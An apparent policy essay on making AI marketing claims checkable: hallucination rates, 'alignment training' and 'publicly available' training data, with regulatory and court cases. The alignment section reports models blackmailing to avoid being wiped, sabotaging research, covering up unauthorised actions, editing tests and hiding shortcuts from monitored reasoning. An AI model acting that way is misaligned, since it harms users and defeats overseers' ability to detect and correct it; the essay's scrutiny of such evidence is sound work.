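| Severe errors per sentence | 2 ÷ 250,000 | 0.0008%, or 1 in 125,000 |

The highest rate is 3,000 times the lowest, and only the lowest would support a claim of "less than 1 in 100,000". A hospital would more naturally count errors per summary, since a doctor reads one summary per patient. If it read the claim that way, it would expect fewer than 54 of 5.4 million summaries to contain a severe error, whereas a rate of 1 in 5,000 summaries would mean 1,080.

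The definition of "severe" can change the rate as much as the choice of denominator. If the company regrades one of the two severe errors as "moderate", the severe rate halves even though the software is no better. Drug companies have made trial results look better in a similar way, by recording side effects under milder names. The company also has to decide whether to count errors before or after a doctor reviews the summary. An error that the doctor deletes before signing could count as a hallucination by the software, or it could be left out because it never reached the patient's file. Both rates are useful, but the second depends partly on how well the doctor catches errors.

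### How many cases a rate of 1 in 100,000 needs

Even with an agreed definition, a very low rate takes a lot of evidence. Let $p$ be the true rate of severe errors per summary. If reviewers read $n$ summaries chosen at random, the chance that they find no severe error is $(1-p)^n$. To support the claim that the rate is below $p$ with 95% confidence, a clean result must be unlikely if the rate is really as high as $p$:

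$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For $p = 1/100{,}000$, $n$ is 299,572, so the reviewers have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If they find one, they need about 474,000 summaries to support the same claim. At five minutes a summary, reading 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person.

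A smaller test supports a weaker claim. A company that finds no severe errors in 20,000 summaries can claim a rate below about 1 in 6,700. In the invented test above, two severe errors in 250,000 sentences gave a rate of 1 in 125,000, but the true rate could plausibly be about 1 in 40,000. The company would have measured a rate low enough to advertise without showing that the true rate is that low.

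The formula assumes that each case is independent, but sentences from the same summary may not be. A model that misreads a patient's history may write five false sentences about it, so 25 sentences from one summary provide less information than 25 from different summaries. Counting the 300,000 sentences in 12,000 summaries therefore reduces the number of summaries needed by less than it appears to. The formula also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, they need twice as many cases. If the company updates its model halfway through the test, the first half of the results apply to a version it no longer sells.

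Pieces had generated enough summaries for a test of this size. An enforcer could ask how many had been reviewed, and whether people or software reviewed them.

### When the model says "I don't know"

A developer can also lower its model's hallucination rate by making the model answer less often. Suppose one model answers all 1,000 questions in a test and gets 100 wrong, while another answers only 500 and gets 75 wrong. The second model has a lower error rate per question (7.5% against 10%) but a higher one per answer (15% against 10%), so each developer can truthfully advertise that its model hallucinates less.

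Most tests push developers the other way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. When a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero, a model does best by always guessing. They propose telling the model in advance how confident it has to be. For a confidence threshold $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that has probability $p$ of being right then expects to score

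$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering, so it should decline.

The stated threshold is useful to a regulator. Buyers can tell from a hallucination rate "at 90% confidence" how readily the model guessed, and an auditor can run the test at several thresholds to check that the model guesses less as the threshold rises. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework ignores how serious an error is. It also treats an answer with one falsehood the same as an answer with ten, although they think it would be natural to consider degrees. A hospital would need to know both how serious the errors are and how many an answer contains.

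### Italy asked for warnings

AGCM avoided having to measure hallucinations. It opened its case against DeepSeek in April 2025 because it believed the company had not told users clearly enough that its models hallucinate. DeepSeek already displayed the line "Generated by AI, for reference only", but in English, even to people writing in Italian. DeepSeek replied that no developer had found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that its users had enough information.

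To end the case, DeepSeek promised a permanent notice in Italian under the chat box. In translation, it reads: "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." A similar notice appears on the sign-up page, and another inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. AGCM accepted the commitments in December 2025 without finding an infringement, and gave DeepSeek 120 days to report that it had carried them out. If DeepSeek breaks the commitments, it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million.

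An official can check these promises in minutes by opening the website, without having to define "hallucination", a word the notice doesn't use. DeepSeek also promised to reduce four kinds of hallucination, which it calls search, rewriting, legal and behavioural. For this promise, the decision describes methods, such as filtering training data and giving the model access to current information, but sets no starting rate, target or test. DeepSeek could carry out every step and produce as many hallucinations as before, and AGCM would have no agreed way to show it.

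AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) announced this settlement and two others in April 2026. In the other two, Mistral and NOVA AI also agreed to permanent warnings. NOVA AI, which gives users access to several companies' chatbots, must explain that it only passes on the chatbots' answers and doesn't combine or process them. AGCM's summary of the two companies' commitments doesn't include a hallucination rate.

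Warnings make sense given the harm AGCM had identified. According to a resolution by Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, the reasoning in the NOVA AI case was that without a warning, people choose a chatbot in the mistaken belief that they can fully rely on it, and that this matters even if the service is free. A warning corrects that belief, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two chatbots that display the same warning when one makes ten times as many mistakes as the other.

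AGCM also accepted that current technology can't eliminate hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues disagree in principle, because a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Few people would pay for such a program, though. The limit AGCM accepted applies to chatbots like DeepSeek's, which try to answer nearly everything.

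### The FTC asked for evidence

The FTC's case against Workado concerned the company's advertising claim that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98.3% accurate. The tool doesn't produce hallucinations, but the dispute was also about what the company had counted and on which cases.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. Workado's customers were mostly checking marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students' best result on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%. The model recognised 53.2% of the non-academic texts written by AI.

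The FTC itself then mixed up two of these figures. Its April 2025 press release gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content. But its complaint defines accuracy as the share of all items that the model classifies correctly, and by that definition the best result was 74.5%. The 53.2% figure excludes human-written text. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human ones. The complaint doesn't mention that number, which would matter most to a student afraid of a false accusation.

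The final order, which the FTC approved 3–0 in August 2025, sets no accuracy figure. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars it from making claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence", which broadly means tests or other expert evidence that qualified people have evaluated objectively and that the profession accepts as accurate. Workado still has to judge which test meets this standard, but it must keep records that would let the FTC judge too. These include its reasons for choosing a metric, the mix of texts in the test, its steps to keep training texts out of the test, and its reasons for thinking that the test resembles customers' use. In 2023, this last requirement would have obliged Workado to explain why research abstracts resemble marketing copy.

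Customers can't see these records. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a proposed order that would have made Workado post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order omits that duty, although one of its definitions still refers to a "Public Statement" provision. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but the agency declined because it thought the order protected consumers well enough. Texas had required Pieces to either publish its method or hire an auditor, but the FTC's order requires neither of Workado.

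### Who answers for a false statement

Courts often don't need an error rate, because the person suing usually complains about one particular statement. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own words. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) adds that they therefore lacked the protection that ordinary search results have, and that Google planned to appeal. On this reasoning, showing that 99.9% of its summaries are correct would presumably not help Google.

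Italian regulators had disagreed about a similar classification. AGCOM thought DeepSeek worked like a search engine and so came under EU rules for online intermediaries, which AGCOM enforces. AGCM tested the comparison by typing "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida with nearly that title. DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. AGCM concluded that a chatbot answers from what it learned in training and searches the web only in some cases.

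In May 2025, an American court reached a different result from Munich's in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The lawsuit had nothing to do with him, and the journalist found out that the claim was false and didn't publish it. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant that a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, and partly because Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. If a court reasons this way, notices like those AGCM obtained would protect the developer as well as the consumer.

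People who pass on false output can be liable too. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, after finding that 21 of the 23 quotations from court decisions in his opening brief were invented. The judges looked for each quotation in the decision that the brief cited, so they did not need to define "hallucination". Anyone with access to a law library could repeat the count.

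Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) notes that rulings on such questions are still rare. Existing rulings deal mostly with harm that has already happened and don't settle what a developer may advertise beforehand. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, mentions a study that found AI Overviews gave incorrect information and stated facts that the cited sources didn't support. A company could advertise a low rate of incorrect information while having a high rate of unsupported facts.

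### A rate that a stranger could check

Pieces could have made its claim checkable with a note like this one, in which the details are again invented:

> *Severe hallucination rate: less than 1 in 100,000 summaries. Doctors from outside the company read 340,000 summaries, chosen at random from those that version 4 drafted in 2026, before hospital staff had corrected them. They looked for any statement that the patient's record contradicts or does not support, and that could have changed the patient's treatment. They found none.*

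This is an operational definition. It specifies what counts as an error, what the reviewers compared it with, how bad it had to be, what the company divided by, which version it tested, and who did the counting. The number of summaries is above 300,000 to allow for errors that the reviewers missed. The company can estimate how many errors they missed by planting false sentences in extra summaries. If the reviewers catch 90% of the planted sentences, the company needs about 333,000 summaries.

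Two doctors will sometimes disagree about whether an error "could have changed the patient's treatment." The company could have two doctors grade every doubtful case, then publish how often they disagree. The note also doesn't cover the missing allergy, because an omission is not an unsupported statement. Omissions need a second count, perhaps of summaries that leave out an allergy or current drug listed in the record. Without that count, the company could lower its advertised rate by having the software leave out anything doubtful.

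An enforcer wouldn't have to repeat the whole test. If the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding even one severe error in 3,000 randomly chosen summaries is below 3%, so a single severe error would be strong evidence against the claim. Reviewers could read 3,000 summaries in 250 hours. The sample would have to be random because customer complaints will contain errors whatever the rate is.

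## "Alignment training": a method, a result or a promise

Unlike Pieces, which advertised a number, a developer that says its model has had "alignment training" gives customers no figure to check, and it isn't obvious what would make the statement false.

The FTC used "alignment training" without defining it in its 2025 order on companion chatbots. The order defines a "Mitigation Measure" as any action "designed to reduce the prevalence or severity of a Negative Impact", and its examples include alignment training, adversarial training and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually means training an existing model further on chosen examples, and adversarial training means training it on inputs meant to make it misbehave. Developers do much of their alignment training by fine-tuning, sometimes with adversarial inputs, so a company could list one training run under all three names.

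The words "designed to" mean that a measure counts even if it fails. The FTC's question about release thresholds instead refers to a product's "alignment with Company standards for deployment". Alignment there is a result, judged by the company's own standards.

An annex to the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to describe "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", but the Act's list of definitions doesn't include alignment. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists "misalignment with human intent" as a tendency that can make a model dangerous, but sets no test for it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, doesn't use the word. It describes conduct instead, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which an enforcer can look for in the model's logs.

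### What developers do under the name

Anthropic's research team page, *Alignment*, describes this work as developing "methods, environments, and datasets" for training its model, Claude, to be helpful, harmless and honest. That description is broader than the FTC's category. It includes teaching a chatbot to stop refusing innocent questions, which makes the chatbot more helpful but may not be intended to reduce harm.

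In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a model to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. The chatbot learns to give the kinds of answers that raters prefer, which may include confident mistakes that they failed to notice.

Another method uses written principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* describes the original version, Anthropic's "Constitutional AI". A model answers a harmful request, a copy of the model criticises the answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, and the first model revises it. After several rounds, the developer trains a new model on the revisions. Next, a model judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and the developer uses those judgments for further training. People write the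 principles, but models do most of the interpreting. A model applying "minimize harm" might count only physical injury in one case and include hurt feelings in the next.

Developers also train models to reason about a specification, a document describing how the model should behave. Each training example includes an answer and the reasons it is right.

### "We trained it this way"

A claim about method is false if the developer never did the training, or did it on a different version of the model. Training records can settle both points, but experiments at Anthropic showed that they reveal much less about how the model will behave.

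Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested models on fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of tests across three kinds of dilemma. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, the rate only fell to 15%.

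Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values worked better. These cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set cut it to about 1%. A much smaller set, in which users faced dilemmas and the AI gave advice, worked as well even though it contained no temptations for the AI. As the last step in preparing this set, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out that step, the rate was 19%.

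Two developers could therefore train on ethical advice, one ending up with a rate of 1% and the other with 19%, and both could truthfully advertise "alignment training". But customers may take the phrase to mean that the model behaves well, just as most shoppers would assume that a skin cream labelled "dermatologist tested" had passed the test. If reasonable customers read it that way, the FTC could treat the phrase as an implied claim about results and ask for evidence of them.

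Records of the method would still be useful in such a case because they help show what the developer knew. Since May 2026, anyone in the industry has been able to read that thousands of examples of good behaviour may barely change a model. A developer that relied only on such examples would struggle to argue that it had a reasonable basis for promising good behaviour.

### "It behaves as intended"

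A claim about results needs a test and a threshold, and the developer must disclose whether it trained the model on anything resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial dilemmas like those in the test. But in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had changed its methods. The researchers call such narrow training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Cars that passed emissions tests but polluted on the road posed a similar problem, although their manufacturer had intended to cheat.

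Later models still have this problem. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, found that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

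A model can also behave as intended in one product and not in another. Almost all of the alignment data Anthropic used to train Claude 4 came from ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues say this had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents, which act on their own by sending emails or running programs. A developer that said "our model is aligned" might have had good evidence for the chatbot but very little for an agent built on the same model.

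In one dilemma about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Businesses often put their own brand on a chatbot built on another company's model, so the developer's figure may not apply to it. A tester working for such a business should therefore use the chatbot's brand name and the business's own instructions.

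The developers don't all test the same things either. Kutasov and colleagues looked for blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes. The "Alignment Assessment" in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means following a task's literal instructions while defeating its purpose, such as editing a test so that faulty software passes. As with hallucination rates, a buyer could not compare misalignment rates that count such different behaviors.

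A 1% rate of misbehavior in these dilemmas does not mean a 1% rate in ordinary use. The researchers design the scenarios to tempt the model, so it may misbehave far less often in tasks like sorting invoices. It may also misbehave in ways that nobody thought to test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues say this does not guarantee safety in every situation. To prove a claim about results false, an enforcer would need a fresh set of scenarios of the kind the claim covers and the developer's threshold, because without a threshold the developer can dismiss each bad act as an exception.

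### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

An enforcer who defined misalignment by intention would have counted a failure as a success in a training run that Google has described. The enforcer might choose this definition because people usually blame deliberate cheating more than clumsy work, and might look for plans to cheat in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's safety report on a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

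Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a fixed set of tasks at the start, and that the number rose by the same 26% as the signs of cheating. The developer could then report any of these changes:

| What the developer counts | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words about cheating, as an index | 100 | 39 | Down 61% |
| Shortcuts the model mentions | 888 | 801 | Down 10% |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 | Up 26% |
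| Shortcuts the model doesn't mention | 112 | 459 | Up about fourfold |

A company that defined misalignment as a stated plan to cheat could truthfully announce an improvement while its model cheated more and hid more of it. If a settlement order used that definition, the company could comply by training the model not to state such plans.

Google used a small run that was not part of any model it sells, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But in a similar run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

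A better definition would count shortcuts in the finished work, regardless of the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. That written reasoning can still help investigators understand an incident if the developer discloses any training that could have taught the model to censor it. Even with disclosure, it may become less useful. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, but few regulators could check such measurements themselves.

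### Specifications and constitutions

"As intended" also depends on the developer's intention, which the developer could decide after seeing what the model did. A published specification prevents this by recording the intention beforehand. OpenAI dates each version of its specification, the Model Spec, so an investigator can use the version in force when a model acted.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls the Model Spec a "public description of how we want our models to behave". The revision organises it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says that current models do not yet fully meet the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters.

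A model that breaks the Spec therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI lied. Emails could disprove OpenAI's statement about what it wants if, for example, they showed that managers had told staff to make users dependent on the chatbot while the Spec promised to support users' own choices. OpenAI also describes what it does, and training records could disprove that description. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company sets boundaries and "trains models to respect them".

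Records might also show that some of the training worked against the published document. Kutasov and colleagues say that fully aligning an advanced model will require further methods, such as a way to ensure that training rewards are consistent with the constitution. A developer could train a model on its constitution and, elsewhere in the same training, reward it for cheating on programming tasks. An investigator should therefore ask about the rewards as well as the training on the constitution.

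Some of the wording is too loose for any evidence to contradict. Newsroom America lists "doing work people can rely on" as part of what the Spec means by care. A firm safety boundary is easier to check if the document specifies what would cross it. Worked examples can help with the loose parts, much as earlier rulings help a judge, but only if the examples cover difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show a reader what to do when those reasons conflict.

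*Statutory Construction* describes such a conflict in a test where GPT-4 had to run a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out because holding them longer might do more harm than good. The first law could justify either decision, so neither clearly shows that the model broke it.

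### Whether an aspiration can deceive

US courts are often reluctant to treat a statement of ideals as a statement of fact. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned following an investigation into his conduct, shareholders sued, arguing that the company's code of ethics had misled them. In 2017, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit. The court considered such a code inherently aspirational, not a promise that everyone at the company would follow it. A developer could argue that its specification is aspirational too.

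That was a securities case, though, and consumer law may be less forgiving. The FTC has brought deception cases against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, even though few customers read them. In 2014, it settled with Snapchat, which had told users that their messages would disappear even though recipients had ways to save them. "We want our models to be honest" is weaker than Snapchat's claim about how its product worked, but a company can strengthen it by using it to sell something. If a sales page tells hospitals that they can trust a model because it follows a published constitution, the hospitals may reasonably take this as a claim about how the model behaves. The developer might then mislead them by leaving out its own finding that the model often departs from that constitution, even if it admits this in a separate blog post.

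SB 53 gives California enforcers a more direct route in some cases by forbidding large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own safety frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule covers an alignment commitment in a safety framework but may not cover the same commitment in a separate specification, so a cautious lawyer would have a reason to keep such commitments out of the framework.

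A developer can state a goal specifically enough for evidence to show whether it was met. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. By January 1, 2027, the system had to match or exceed the combined findings of all participants in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. In October it announced that it had met the goal, but the evidence is weaker because Anthropic judged the comparison itself.

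Cheng pointed out in autumn 2026 that the roadmap had no goal for alignment. Anthropic could write one in the same form. For example, it could commit to keeping a new model's rate of misbehaviour below 1% on dilemmas that outsiders write after the model's training ends. The outsiders would also have to decide what counts as misbehaviour, using the constitution Anthropic had published beforehand.

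## "Publicly available data": reachable, lawful or permitted

Developers usually describe a model's training data in a sentence or two of its system card, the report they publish with the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, listed information "publicly available on the internet", information from partners, and information that users and human trainers had provided. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) still uses the phrase and applies it to text, images, audio and video.

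In March 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, what data the company had used to train its video generator, Sora. Murati said it was publicly available and licensed data, but wasn't sure whether that included YouTube videos and declined to go into details. Murati said videos from Facebook and Instagram might be included if they were "publicly available to use". Adding "to use" shifts the meaning from access to permission. Anyone can watch a YouTube video, but YouTube's terms forbid automated downloading without permission. Murati's answer could therefore have been true if "publicly available" meant that OpenAI could reach the videos, but false if it meant that OpenAI was allowed to use them.

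### Five meanings and four datasets

"Publicly available" can mean at least five things:

1. Reachable: a person or program can get to the data over the internet.
2. Free: getting it costs nothing.
3. Lawfully published: whoever put it online had the right to.
4. Licensed: the owner has given others permission to reuse it.
5. Checkable: an outsider who doubts the developer's account can obtain the same data.

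Anthropic's notice on model training describes publicly available information as coming from web pages "freely available to anyone" who browses, which combines two meanings, reachable and lawful. OpenAI writes that it "does not pursue partnerships solely for access to publicly available data", which suggests that it sees no need to license data it can already reach.

The table shows how the meanings apply to four kinds of data. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to visit certain parts of a site, but the file doesn't block them.

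| Dataset | Reachable | Free | Lawfully published | Licensed | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News site behind a paywall | Yes, for subscribers | No | Yes | Only if the publisher signs a deal | Yes, for a fee |
| Pirated book library | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only by downloading pirated books |
| Public social media posts | Yes, sometimes after logging in | Yes | Mostly | Rarely, since users license the platform and not strangers | Partly, because users delete posts |
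| Site whose robots.txt forbids crawling | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by hand |

A developer may have articles from paywalled sites, even though these sites look like the easiest to exclude. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, cites a report in the *Atlantic* that Common Crawl ignores paywalls. Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. OpenAI trains on these copies, but says its own crawler "is not designed to circumvent captchas or paywalls". That can be true even if a model was trained on thousands of subscriber-only articles.

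Permission can also change over time. Anthropic tells site owners that blocking its crawler, ClaudeBot, signals that their "future materials" should stay out of its training data. It doesn't promise to remove pages it collected earlier. Since October 30, 2026, it has also recognised a general "no AI training" signal, but if a site's robots.txt has a rule that names ClaudeBot, Anthropic follows that rule instead. A site whose owner once allowed ClaudeBot by name and later adds the general signal could therefore still end up in a training set.

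### What the pirated books cost Anthropic

A pirate library is reachable and free, so it would fit Anthropic's description of publicly available information even though its copies are unlawful. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims in *Bartz v. Anthropic* over books it had downloaded from such libraries.

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. A group of authors sued, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without permission. Scanning the purchased books was fair use too. But downloading pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library was not, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly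 480,000 works.

The judge's distinction depended on how Anthropic had obtained each copy, which the term "publicly available" doesn't specify. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, says that some of the data comes from "acquired physical texts". That wording at least distinguishes paper sources from websites, but "acquired" could cover books that Anthropic bought, borrowed or received as gifts.

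### California's privacy law asks whether publication was lawful

The California Consumer Privacy Act excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal information, so companies owe people far fewer duties over it. The statutory definition has three branches:

- information "lawfully made available from federal, state, or local government records";
- information that a business has "a reasonable basis to believe is lawfully made available to the general public", either by the consumer or from widely distributed media;
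- information from someone to whom the consumer disclosed it, if the consumer did not restrict it to a specific audience.

Biometric information that a business collects without the consumer's knowledge never counts as publicly available. A company may therefore treat a selfie on an open profile as publicly available, but not the face measurements it secretly takes from the selfie.

California chose the third meaning, lawful publication, and softened it in the second branch with "reasonable basis to believe". Suppose a hacker posts stolen medical records on a forum and a crawler picks them up. The hacker had no right to publish them, but a developer that crawled a billion pages might argue that it had a reasonable basis to believe a typical page was lawfully published. The statute doesn't specify whether the developer needs a reasonable basis for each page or only for the crawl as a whole.

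### Canada's list and the Clearview dispute

Canada's federal privacy law instead uses a closed list, which the government wrote in 2001. Companies can use personal information without consent if it appears in:

- a public telephone directory, where subscribers can refuse to be listed;
- a professional or business directory;
- a public registry set up under a statute;
- the public record of a court or tribunal;
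- a publication, "including a magazine, book or newspaper", if the person provided the information.

For professional directories, registries and court records, the company's use must also relate directly to the reason the information is there. A lawyer's directory entry is available to someone looking for a lawyer, but not necessarily to someone building a database of faces. None of the five meanings above limits the purpose for which data can be used.

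Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, copied more than three billion images from the web and argued that they were publicly available. In February 2021, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and those of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec rejected that argument, holding that social media pages were not "publications" of the kind the law listed. Alberta's own privacy act has a similar list, and that December the province's commissioner ordered Clearview to stop operating there. Clearview challenged both the commissioner's reading of "publicly available" and the constitutionality of the law (privacylawyer.ca, 2025).

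In May 2025, Justice Colin Feasby of the Alberta Court of King's Bench found the commissioner's narrow reading reasonable, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. But he ruled that the law, read that way, was unconstitutional because it restricted freedom of expression too much. Sookman (2025) explains the problem using the example of search engines, which index personal information that people have put online themselves and can't ask each of them for consent. Torys (2025) reports that the court removed the reference to magazines, books and newspapers, so that "publication" could take its ordinary meaning and cover material people had deliberately posted online.

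Clearview won the argument over the definition, but Feasby upheld the order that it stop collecting images of Albertans, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Alberta’s personal information protection law ruled partly unconstitutional*. The act separately requires a reasonable purpose, and the commissioner had reasonably found that Clearview lacked one. A legislature that keeps such a second test can define "publicly available" broadly, because the test can still rule out particular uses of the data. Without it, people who object to a particular use have to argue that a photograph on an open web page isn't public, which most readers would find odd.

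The ruling doesn't bind the federal commissioner, although another article on Mondaq argues that the federal exception is probably unconstitutional for the same reasons.

### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides this content into public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data, AI-generated synthetic data and other data. The template covers alignment training and fine-tuning as well as initial training.

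The Commission kept the phrase "publicly available" for only one category of dataset. These datasets are compiled by a third party, free to the public, and readily downloadable "as a whole or in predefined chunks". This definition combines the first, second and fifth meanings. The Commission adds that free availability does not mean the content is free of rights, so the definition deliberately leaves out the fourth. It also doesn't require lawful publication, so a pirate library that offers its whole collection as a download would seem to qualify.

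A developer must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets it used for that type of content. At most 33 text datasets can pass that threshold. In a hypothetical case, a developer that used public datasets containing 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, would have to name any dataset with more than 300 billion. If a book averages 100,000 tokens, a pirated collection of seven million books contains 700 billion, so the developer would have to name it. A collection of 200,000 books contains 20 billion, so a general description would be enough.

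For scraped data, the developer must name its crawlers, state when the data was collected, and describe how the crawlers treat paywalls, passwords and robots.txt. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the size of the content, in the form "example.com". Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

*EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) pointed out that the Commission hadn't made clear whether to rank domains separately for each type of content. An hour of video can take up more storage than a year of a local newspaper's articles, so a single ranking by file size could fill the list with video sites and leave out most newspapers.

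A larger gap is that the domain list covers only what the developer scraped itself or had someone scrape for it. Pages taken from Common Crawl belong under public datasets, so a model could be trained on thousands of a newspaper's articles without the newspaper appearing on a fully compliant list. The publisher could search Common Crawl's index, but would need to know which version the developer used.

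Developers have to say even less about private data. For datasets they license commercially from copyright owners, they only have to confirm that such licences exist and tick the types of content. They need to name other private datasets only if these are already publicly known. The Commission reasons that copyright owners already know about the licences they signed, but this leaves everyone else with little to check.

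### What three developers filed

The Commission's AI Office could enforce the requirement from August 2, 2026. The Commission wants a summary published no later than the model's release. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries around the time they released the models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, released in November 2025, but is dated July 2026 and marked as the first version. The last row gives grades from AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which tracks these documents.

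| What the template asks for | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | None |
| Top 10% of domain names | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories | Kinds of site, and ".com, .org, and .net" | Kinds of site, such as government and research |
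| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Only the model's knowledge cut-off, January 2025 |
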